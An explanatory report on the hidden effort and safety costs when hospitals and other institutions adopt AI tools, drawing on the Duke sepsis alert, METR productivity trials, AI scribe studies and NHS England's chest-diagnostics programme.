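# How institutions underestimate the effort of using AI safely, and what it costs

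## What an institution has to learn when it adopts AI

Hospitals, law firms, courts and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to flag patients who may be deteriorating, search case law, draft documents and sort applications. Deployment means putting such a system into live work, where its output affects real cases. Even if the software arrives finished, the organisation still has to learn how to work with it, and people can be harmed in the meantime. Safety cost is the harm to patients, clients or citizens that would not have occurred without the deployment, or with a better-prepared one. Delaying deployment can also harm people, when the system would have caught something that staff missed. For any adoption, the practical question is where organisations misjudge the effort and when that hurts people.

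Duke University Hospital in North Carolina went through this whole process when it adopted an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. In the months before the alert was introduced, only 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department got antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. On 5 November 2018 the hospital switched on Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning system that recalculates every hour how likely each adult in the department is to develop sepsis. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watches the results on a tablet, checks the charts of high-risk patients and phones the emergency doctor, who decides on treatment. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the work it took to put the system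 into use.

Each nurse had to become skilled with the tool. The nurses trained in person on a test version filled with invented patients, then worked out for themselves how to phone a busy doctor about a patient they had never seen. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 15 of the nurses and doctors for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020) and found that nurses had begun to group several patients into one call, avoid calling during shift changes, and open with a detail from the chart.

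The workflow also had to change. Rapid response nurses had barely dealt with emergency doctors before. To get treatment completed, they at first called a charge nurse, who ran patient intake and was responsible for passing the message on. That worked badly, so they switched to calling the bedside nurse directly. Managing the system also took a committee of nurses, doctors and administrators, who approved every change and received weekly figures on how many alerts there were and how promptly patients were treated.

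Duke also had to work out the tool's settings. For three months before launch, it ran Sepsis Watch in shadow mode, on live cases with the output hidden from the staff treating them. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases, and the team chose an alert threshold based as much on what one nurse could handle as on sepsis, so that each nurse would face at most four high-risk alerts an hour.

Duke planned a 12-month pilot, but the project took years and about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the work of students and clinical fellows. The case shows what the work involved, but Sendak and colleagues give no figures on whether patients did better. Other institutions seem to have needed similar effort. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a study of 15 US medical centres whose leaders found sepsis alerts complex and resource-intensive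 to introduce, and had particular difficulty getting clinicians to accept them. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, found something similar in industrial maintenance, where specialists had to interpret the AI output together, adapt their workflows and refine the rules. Managers often plan for less work than this. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position: Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost*, argue that decision-makers increasingly assume the gains will follow from adoption alone.

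The gains can still be large. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which patients in emergency departments with sepsis alerts had a 19% lower risk of death. Those departments may have improved their sepsis care in other ways at the same time, so the alerts may not explain the whole difference. But the result is a reason not to assume that delaying adoption is the safe choice.

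### Learning curves

A learning curve is the change in error rate or time per task as people and organisations gain experience with a tool. The learning period runs from first live use until performance stops improving with experience. Both ideas are familiar from medical devices. According to *Critical Review of European Health-Economic Guidelines for the Health Technology Assessment*, a device's full benefit may come only after an introductory period because devices, unlike most drugs, depend heavily on the person handling them.

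A learning period can be short for each user and still include most of the patients. *Robotic cholecystectomy during surgical training* reports on 441 gallbladder removals at a teaching centre, where the learning phase ended at the 29th procedure. The count evidently restarts with each surgeon, because 351 of the 441 patients had their operation during that phase. Five of the six complications also occurred then, about as many as chance alone would produce.

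Chatbot users also seem to improve with practice, though the evidence is weaker. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than newer users. However, Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded, and the longer-standing group presumably excluded people who had left because they got little out of it.

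Organisations have learning curves too. *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (INFORMS, 2001) summarises a study in which Gary Pisano, Richard Bohmer and Amy Edmondson timed 660 operations at 16 hospitals that had adopted the same minimally invasive heart surgery after the same three-day training. One of the fastest-learning hospitals was slower than average for its first seven cases, but by its 50th it needed an estimated 132 minutes for a comparable operation, against an average of 220. Its surgeon had picked people who had worked together before and kept the team unchanged for the first 15 cases. One of the worst performers, a nationally renowned academic centre, had chosen its team largely by who was available. Speed is only a rough proxy for safety, but the differences between hospitals are hard to attribute to the equipment or the training.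 After 165 interviews at 16 hospitals, Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano concluded in *Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams* (2000) that much of the difficulty arose because the new technology disrupted old routines and teams had to relearn how to work together.

Performance may also fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. A method that did well in a trial can work less well on an ordinary ward. Implementation science is the study of why only some methods keep working in routine use.

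### Why AI is harder to learn than earlier equipment

Past cases are a weaker guide to the next one when AI is involved, because its errors are uneven. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which a chatbot working alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic cases than doctors using conventional resources. (Access to the chatbot helped doctors little. Those who could use it scored 76%, against 74% for those who couldn't.) Yet in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of basic tasks, far newer models still gave wrong answers, about three-quarters of them because they misperceived an image. In 40% of the model-question pairs that failed, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Such near misses are harder to spot than nonsense, and a nurse or clerk who has watched a system handle hard cases well has little reason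 to expect them on easy ones.

The output also reads fluently even when it is wrong. A hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist, and the wording may give no sign that it is false. This may feed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. The bias is older than chatbots, and researchers first described it in aviation. It is plausible but untested that fluent wording makes it worse, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

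People trained to use AI can still fall for its fluent errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half, after adjustment. NEJM Clinician called the danger a "fluency trap". All the participants had been trained, so the trial cannot show how much the training helped.

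The tool can also change after staff have got used to it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who learns over a year that she can trust a system's advice on elderly patients. If an update then makes the system better on average but worse on the elderly, her experience misleads her, and she and the system together may do worse than before. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that updates can introduce new errors in models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Moving from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 lost 4.8% of the older model's correct judgements under one set of instructions and 11.5% under another. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal signal for predicting which cases an update will make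 worse.

Companies that host AI models replace versions on their own schedules, as *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) warns, so an organisation's system that passed its tests one month may produce materially different output the next. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses the term "silent updates" for changes that noticeably alter what users get but are not publicly disclosed. These include changes to a safety filter, even if the underlying model stays the same.

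### Telling a defect from a poor fit or inexperience

Problems that appear soon after launch have three broad explanations. The tool may have a defect that practice cannot remove, it may fit badly with the work around it, or the people using it may still be new to it. Each calls for a different remedy. More training will not fix a defect, and an institution that withdraws a sound tool because staff are still learning loses its benefits.

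At Duke, Sandhu and colleagues recorded problems with a sepsis model that came from doctors' inexperience, poor fit with their work, and the model itself. Early on, some doctors did not know who was calling them or why, and feared lawsuits if they declined to treat, but this eased with time. Doctors also complained that the calls interrupted their work, and the hospital later stopped calling when a doctor had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. One doctor had noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call an hour later, so the alert repeated a suspicion the doctor already had. The designers had deliberately included doctors' orders in the model's inputs because this made it more accurate overall, and more practice on the ward could not stop these calls. The new calling rule probably spared doctors some of them, but it did not change the model.

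An institution can often find the cause of errors by seeing what reduces them. If errors fall as the same people handle more cases, with the tool and workflow unchanged, inexperience was the likely cause. If they fall only when somebody rearranges the work, the tool and the workflow were a poor fit. If neither change reduces errors, the tool itself may be at fault. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example of a faulty tool. The model DeepSeek-V3 was poor at counting the letters in a word, partly because such models take in text as chunks of several letters. More practice by users would not have fixed this, but DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems step by step, counts letters reliably.

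Researchers who monitor medical devices have put part of this into mathematics. Davis, Ssemaganda and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating complex patient populations with hierarchical learning effects to support methods development*, combine three risks:

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Here p₁ is the risk from the patient's condition and the treatment itself, p₂ the risk from the clinician's inexperience and p₃ the risk from the institution's inexperience. With invented values of 10%, 5% and 3%, the chance of harm is about 17%. As cases accumulate, p₂ and p₃ shrink towards zero and the 10% remains. The formula treats the three risks as independent, which Davis and colleagues concede is a simplification, since an institution's policies can affect how fast its clinicians learn. With an AI system, the remaining risk can also include the effect of a poor fit, so somebody has to try a redesign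 before a flat learning curve can be blamed on the tool itself.

Davis and colleagues cite studies that attribute 50–70% of adverse events with newly approved heart devices to clinicians still learning to use them. After the launch of the Cypher stent, a tube that holds a heart artery open, reports of blood clots and deaths made the device look dangerous. Investigators found that some clinicians were not following the instructions on sizing and use, and the US Food and Drug Administration issued a reminder, when it might otherwise have ordered a recall.

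Often the evidence will not separate the causes so clearly. A children's hospital in Pittsburgh introduced computerised order entry, in which doctors type prescriptions and test orders into a computer, across the whole hospital in six days. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) report in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* that the death rate among children transferred from other hospitals rose from 2.80% (39 of 1,394) before the change to 6.57% (36 of 548) in the five months after it. A Seattle hospital then installed the same system, after its leaders had discussed the problems with their Pittsburgh counterparts. They prepared standard sets of orders to save typing, let staff obtain emergency drugs outside the system and insisted that doctors and nurses keep talking face to face. *Computerized provider order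 entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) reports no change in intensive-care deaths over 13 months.

That looks like a poor fit that redesign fixed. But Sittig and colleagues argued in *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* that five months had been too short for Pittsburgh's doctors to adapt, which would make inexperience the cause. Seven specialists compared the studies for Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues' *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (2006) and judged them barely comparable. The Seattle result weakens the case that the software was deadly in itself, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from poor fit and how much from inexperience.

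Anyone applying the test also has to check that the cases stayed equally hard. *Anatomical Risk Factors for Technical Failure of the Perclose Vascular Closure Device* studied a device that seals a punctured artery. The more experienced operators had more failures, most likely because colleagues sent them the emergencies and the difficult access sites. A hospital that gives its best AI users the hardest cases could see the same pattern and conclude that practice does not help.

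Automation bias falls partly under more than one of the three causes. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Their experience was with mammograms, not the product, and it reduced the effect without removing it. Redesign also helps. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, those who saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating beside each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. Three of the six recommendations were deliberately wrong, so the gain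 could well be smaller in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

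## Why forecasts of effort and benefit come out wrong

Before signing a contract, an institution has to estimate how much an AI system will save and how much work it will take to introduce. Its evidence is mostly the vendor's figures and the impressions of people who have tried the tool. Researchers have compared both with measured time, mainly in software development and medical note-taking. Both were often too optimistic, though in one well-known trial the users underestimated the benefit.

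### Users misjudge their own time savings

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but AI increased it by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

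The programmers' estimates correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell a long task from a short one. Their mistake was about AI in particular. Outside experts did worse, even though METR described the study to them and offered to pay them for accuracy. The 34 economics experts predicted time savings of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using the main tool. But these programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, which left the AI less to contribute, and people working on unfamiliar code may not have been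 slowed down.

Programmers using newer tools may no longer be slowed down. In a February update, METR (2026) described a second trial that began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. The ten who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no saving, or even a small slowdown.

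METR thinks programmers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but it does not trust its new figures. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and probably understated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to record how long each task took.

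Self-reports are still a poor measure of how much AI helps. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people take on tasks that AI makes quick but that matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they could have read in a table. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

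People can also underestimate how much a tool helps. In a 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, freelance programmers with the tool finished 56% faster but put their gain at about 35%. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) attributes the difference between this trial and METR's to the complexity of the work. Everyone in the Copilot trial wrote the same basic web server, and automatic tests showed them whether it worked. Google gave 96 of its engineers a more complex task in 2024, and *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated a time saving of about 21%, with a wide margin of error. A sales demonstration is likely to be more like the web server task than a hospital's or law firm's ordinary caseload, so a buyer who sees a real and impressive gain in the demonstration can still misjudge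 the gain in their own work.

### AI scribes save minutes a day

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. According to Lobentanzer, Microsoft advertised that its scribe, DAX Copilot, saved clinicians five minutes per encounter on average. Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, had observers time nine clinicians in Singapore through 169 consultations. Documentation took 5.3 minutes per patient without a scribe, so a five-minute saving would have eliminated nearly all of it, but it still took 4.5 minutes with one. The total time per patient did not change significantly, though clinicians spent more of the consultation looking at the patient. Microsoft may have been counting other work besides the note, but a clinic that had planned its appointments around a five-minute saving would have greatly overestimated the time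 available.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For two months, 238 physicians in 14 specialties were assigned to one of two AI scribes, DAX or Nabla, or to no scribe. Physicians with Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% compared with those who had no scribe. With DAX the difference was 1.7%, which could easily have been chance. Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. Both groups reported somewhat less burnout and a lower workload, but the trial was too small to confirm this.

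Newer and larger studies have found smaller savings than advertised. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who had received an AI scribe at five US academic centres with 6,772 who had not. The scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation, or about 10% less, for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly, and clinicians saw roughly one extra patient every two weeks. At four of the five centres the clinicians had opted in, so reluctant colleagues might save less time. A randomised trial described in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* found that clinicians saved 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day and were less exhausted.

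Reviewers remain cautious about the overall evidence. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, but most of the studies were of low quality and their results varied widely. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) rates the certainty of a time saving as low, since the plausible effects range from a large saving to an increase in time spent.

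Doctors' impressions of how much time AI saved them were no more reliable than programmers'. At the University of California, San Francisco, 252 doctors who had chosen to use an AI scribe answered a survey about it, and 86.5% said it had reduced their documentation time. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compares their answers with the time logged by the records system and finds no overall association. A doctor whose logged time had not changed had a 31% predicted chance of saying the scribe had cut it significantly, compared with 43% for a doctor who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

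As a group, the doctors were right. Their average logged time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, although the study had no comparison group for this figure. But nobody could tell from their answers which of them had saved time. A scribe spares doctors from remembering the conversation, and that relief may feel like time saved even when their logged time has not fallen. The relief is a real benefit, but it does not free up any appointments. If a hospital raised its patient targets because of such a survey, some doctors would get more work and no more time to do it.

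*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a similar mismatch in one medical group's pilot. Most doctors in the pilot reported saving hours a week outside the clinic, but logs showed that the heaviest users spent 13.6 minutes a day less on notes, a little over an hour in a five-day week. The survey and the logs covered different groups of doctors, which may explain some of the gap.

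### Where the overestimates come from

Lobentanzer links these errors to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take even when they know that similar work has overrun. This probably explains much of the error in effort forecasts. A project team imagines a smooth introduction and leaves out the committee meetings, the redesigned workflow and the second round of training. Duke, for example, planned a 12-month pilot for its sepsis alert and needed years.

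The planning fallacy explains the errors in METR's trial less well. The outside experts were not forecasting their own work, yet their forecasts were less accurate than the programmers'. The programmers also still believed, after doing the tasks, that AI had made them faster. Some of them found that working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake ease for speed.

Forecasts also tend to count the time a tool saves in producing a draft but leave out the time someone spends checking and correcting it. Programmers in METR's trial spent about 9% of their time on AI-assisted tasks reviewing and cleaning up the output, and most said they had to make major changes to the AI's code. The UCLA physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", so they could not safely sign a note without reading it. Lobentanzer also describes a study of 99 clinicians in which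 DAX cut documentation time by about 46 seconds per patient, but time in the records system after hours went up, apparently because some of the work had moved to the evening.

Buyers also tend to assume that staff will use the tool every time. If DAX had saved the full five minutes whenever a UCLA physician switched it on, the average across all visits would still have been under 1.7 minutes, because physicians used it in only a third of them. A simple calculation puts the two problems together:

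average saving per visit = share of visits with the tool × (drafting time saved − checking time)

Suppose an AI scribe saves five minutes of drafting per visit, but each note takes two minutes to check and doctors use the scribe in a third of visits. The average saving is one minute per visit. Over 20 visits a day, the buyer expected to save 100 minutes and saves 20. The forecast is five times too high even if the vendor's five-minute claim is accurate. The checking time and the number of visits are invented for this example.

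In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes per eight patient hours, compared with 16 minutes for adopters overall. But those clinicians chose to use it that often, presumably in part because it suited their work, so pushing everyone else to the same level might not produce the same saving. At San Francisco, doctors who were already slow at documentation got most of the benefit, and efficient ones gained little. A pilot made up of volunteers who are struggling with paperwork will therefore show a larger benefit than the full rollout.

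### Measures that do not match the promise

A forecast can also go wrong because the number behind it measures something other than what the institution hopes to gain. METR's programmers produced 47% more lines of code per forecast hour with AI, in the same trial in which AI slowed them down. A manager who counted lines would have reported a gain in productivity. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) gives a more recent example from a US health system. Closing a patient's chart sooner is useful, but closure time measures how long the chart stays open, not how many minutes the doctor works on it. "Up to" also means that 39% is the best result rather than the typical one.

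The setting in which a benefit is measured affects a forecast as much as the unit does. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026) reports that scribes cut documentation time by 69.1% in simulated primary-care visits, about seven times the reduction Rotenstein and colleagues found in routine work, where clinicians often left the scribe switched off. Reported accuracy can fall in the same way, as it did when outsiders tested the widely used Epic sepsis model.

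Some of an AI tool's apparent benefit may have happened without it. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per encounter among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 among physicians without a scribe. A hospital that looked only at its users would have credited the scribe with the full 0.5-minute reduction, even though non-users' time also fell by 0.3 minutes.

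People also introduce errors when they repeat research findings. *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes* (Shroff, 2026) presents Rotenstein and colleagues' result as 16 minutes saved per visit, when it was 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient time. Over 20 visits a day, saving 16 minutes per visit would cut documentation by more than five hours, but clinicians in the study were spending only about 2.7 hours on it in total. An institution's account of its own research can also mislead. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that 32% of adopters used the scribe in at least half of visits, but this counts 452 clinicians whose use was unknown as having used it in less than half. Among those whose use was known, the share was 43%.

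Lobentanzer advises institutions to write down the expected benefit before deployment, subtract the effort of human oversight, and later measure the result in the same units. For an AI scribe, the unit might be minutes of documentation per scheduled hour, measured across all the doctors who were offered it. This would let the institution find out if its forecast was wrong, though it would not make the forecast right.

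### Average scores and weak spots

Forecasts of reliability have a further problem, because a system's average score can differ from what its users experience. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains this with a bridge. Each pylon is a task that the AI gets right. Between pylons the AI has to fill in the answer from what it knows nearby, and the planks sag more on longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, and an engineer's report would give that number. But somebody walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is:

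0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A buyer who could tolerate spans of up to 6 metres would approve the bridge based on the engineer's average, but the spans people were on as they crossed would average more than 6 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A task that arrives at random is likewise more likely to land in a long gap, because long gaps take up more room.

In the full model, Gans scatters the pylons at random with density λ. The average gap is then 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. For a task at point x between pylons at a and b, the expected squared error is:

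(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The expected error is zero at either end of a gap and highest halfway between. Averaged over a gap of length X, it is X/6. A buyer who uses the average gap, 1/λ, therefore expects an error of 1/(6λ), while the worker faces an average error of 1/(3λ), twice as much. Whether it makes sense to rely on the system for everything depends on how much error the work can tolerate, which is less when mistakes are serious or hard to check.

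A better model helps but is still uneven. If developers double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and the average span under a user's feet falls to 3.4 metres, well within the buyer's limit. But users still cover 80% of the distance on the longer spans, so the average they experience remains 36% longer than the advertised one. This may be why staff keep running into surprising failures even as test scores climb.

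Users who can tell which tasks the AI handles reliably do much better. They can use it for those tasks and do the rest themselves, so they benefit even from a system too unreliable to use for everything. Gans's model implies that users learn this slowly from experience when the tasks are varied, so a budget that allows for one training session is probably too small.

The factor of two comes from a theoretical model and depends on the pylons being scattered at random and tasks arriving evenly across the whole range. If a clinic's cases cluster where the AI is strong, its staff could see fewer errors than they would expect from the published score. In either case, the relevant score is the AI's score on the institution's own mix of cases.

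### Claims that most AI projects fail

Forecasts can also be too pessimistic, and a manager who has read that 80% or 95% of AI projects fail may reasonably wonder whether to start one. *Over 80% of government AI projects fail* (2026) is a news article about a policy brief by IVADO, a Canadian AI consortium, and the University of Ottawa. According to the article, the figure in its headline comes from general industry data and may not reflect the public sector. The article does not define failure, and the brief is a set of recommendations, not a study of how government projects turned out.

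A hospital or an agency can learn very little about its own chances from such a percentage without knowing how success was defined. For the two scribes in the UCLA trial, the failure rate over the same two months is 50% if success means a measurable saving of time, 100% if it means that doctors use the tool in most visits, and possibly zero if it means less burnout. Anyone planning around the 95% figure first needs to know which projects the original researchers counted, what they required for success, and how long they waited before deciding.

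## Listing and timing the work: the English chest-scan programme

A realistic forecast needs a list of the tasks and some evidence of how long they take. A programme in England has unusually good records of both. In June 2023 NHS England, which oversees the public health service, announced the AI Diagnostic Fund, which put £21 million into AI for chest X-rays and CT scans at 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. The tools mark possible signs of lung cancer and other problems, and most also move urgent scans up the queue. A member of staff still reads every scan and makes the decision.

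NHS England expected contracts to be in place by November 2023 and live use to begin in December. The first trusts went live in spring 2024. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were live. In June 2025, 23 still were not.

Researchers followed the preparations as they happened. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues) draws on 51 interviews, 57 observations of meetings and training sessions, and 166 documents. The material came from 10 of the 12 imaging networks (regional groups of trusts that cooperate on scanning) and, in more depth, from six trusts in three of those networks. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same material and adds an inventory of costs.

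The researchers had also planned to study staff using the tools on real patients, but the launch was delayed so long that they could describe little beyond the preparations. Interviewees' comments about benefits were therefore mostly expectations. One of the two networks that did not take part in the study was having serious difficulty with its own deployment, so the detailed accounts may not include the worst delays.

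### The tasks and the people

| Stage | Tasks | Who did them |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Agree what the tool should do and for which patients; describe the local IT; write questions for suppliers | Network staff, radiologists, radiographers, IT and procurement specialists |
| Tender | Recruit a panel; read and score the bids; agree on a winner | The panel, sometimes with finance staff and service managers |
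| Contract | Decide who signs; answer the losing bidders; settle terms | Network leads, trusts' legal and procurement teams |
| IT integration | Connect the tool to the systems that store scans and manage reports; test it on old scans; run it in shadow mode | Trust IT staff, the supplier, senior radiologists |
| Governance | Write a hazard log, a data protection assessment and operating procedures; get them approved | Clinical safety officers, information governance staff, whoever led the project |
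| Training | Train a few "super users", who train their colleagues; record who has finished | The supplier, radiologists, radiographers |
| Monitoring | Collect figures from before the launch; repeat at intervals afterwards | Data analysts where a trust had them, otherwise radiology staff |

Very little of this is work on the AI itself. People who already have full-time jobs do most of the work, and every trust has to repeat several of the tasks.

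Each network received between four and nine bids. Panel members complained that there was too much paperwork, that some of it was too technical for them, and that bids ignored the local IT systems described in the specification. Some doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. At least one network scored its bids over Christmas, during a strike by junior doctors. Some networks reduced the work by asking members to score only the questions in their own field.

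Contracts then ran four to ten months late in the three networks the researchers studied closely. Every network received queries from losing bidders, ranging from requests for feedback to legal challenges, and several network leads had never dealt with such queries before. The networks also had no authority to sign for their member trusts. Some chose a lead trust to sign for the rest, while in others each trust did its own contracting. According to Ramsay and colleagues, these arrangements delayed the next stage by several weeks.

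IT integration went fastest where the trusts already shared one system for storing scans. Elsewhere the supplier and the local IT staff often had to repeat the work for each trust. One network took the opportunity to move all its trusts onto a common system, which delayed the AI but should make the next tool easier to install.

Governance work was also repeated, because trusts had their own forms and committees, and many could not or would not accept a document in another trust's format. Some committees met so rarely that finished paperwork had to wait for the next meeting.

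Training was quick by comparison, but staff struggled to find time for it. Some who attended still lacked confidence and had wanted practice cases.

Monitoring was harder than expected. NHS England would not release the money until a trust had supplied figures on its service before AI, and seven networks had trouble producing them quickly. In many trusts, the scan records and the cancer records were in separate systems. Staff could not always link a CT scan to the X-ray that had prompted it, which they needed to do to find out whether using the AI led to more people being sent for CT scans.

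Interviewees thought a dedicated project manager made a large difference at every stage. One network manager said the trust that had one was "flying ahead". A radiographer without one described learning from mistakes while also doing clinical work. These are impressions, and a trust organised enough to appoint a project manager might have been quick anyway. But Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the evaluators, also reports that putting non-specialists in charge delayed the launch in some places.

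The grant did not fund much of this labour. Ramsay and colleagues found no extra money in their inventory of costs for releasing staff to be trained, for the super users' time, or for the safety paperwork. Trusts absorbed this work, so a budget copied from the grant would have omitted it.

### Where the lateness built up

The dates for the three closely studied networks show how much of the delay came before anyone signed a contract. The months late are counted from November 2023 for contracts and December 2023 for live use.

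| Network | Contract signed | Months late | First trust live | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2024 | 4 | September 2024 | 9 |
| B | May 2024 | 6 | July 2024 | 7 |
| C | September 2024 | 10 | January 2025 | 13 |

The three networks were a combined 29 months late in getting their first trusts live, and 20 months of that delay came before they signed. Three networks are too few to establish a general rule, but a hospital that worries mainly about the technical work may overlook the stage where most of the delay occurs.

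### The NASSS framework

The evaluators organised their findings using NASSS (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability), a framework that Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues published in 2017 to explain why so many health technologies fail to last. The user rates each of seven domains as simple, complicated (many parts, but predictable) or complex (parts that affect one another in ways nobody can fully plan for). The more domains are complex, the less likely the technology is to become routine.

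The condition is the illness the technology is for. X-rays miss about one in five cases of lung cancer, according to UCLH (2026), a London hospital trust that led a trial of these tools. Nine of the ten networks in the study wanted the AI to look for cancer, six for other conditions such as collapsed lungs, five for misplaced feeding or breathing tubes and three for fractures. Each extra use needs its own rule about who acts on a finding.

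The technology part of the framework covers what the tool does, what users have to know and how dependable the supply is. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* summarises a 2026 comparison in which different products often flagged different patients. A trust therefore cannot assume that its earlier tests still hold if it replaces one product with another. This matters in practice because one trust had to stop using its tool after the supplier went bankrupt.

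The value proposition, or what each party stands to gain, varied between trusts. Those with long queues cared most about prioritisation, while those with past accidents involving feeding tubes wanted the tool to spot misplaced tubes. A department that already reports its X-rays promptly has less to gain from faster reporting, whatever the average benefit across the country.

Adopters are the staff, patients and carers who have to accept the tool. Some senior doctors worried about who would be accountable if a condition was missed, and the training did not deal with this. Four networks planned to tell patients through posters, leaflets or the media, and two had no plans to tell them.

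The organisation domain covers an institution's capacity to take on something new. People in long-established networks already knew whom to ask when they needed a radiologist or a procurement lawyer, while those in newer networks had to find out.

The wider system includes politics, regulation and law. Pressure on waiting times led to the programme and its tight deadline, and also left hospital staff with little time to meet that deadline.

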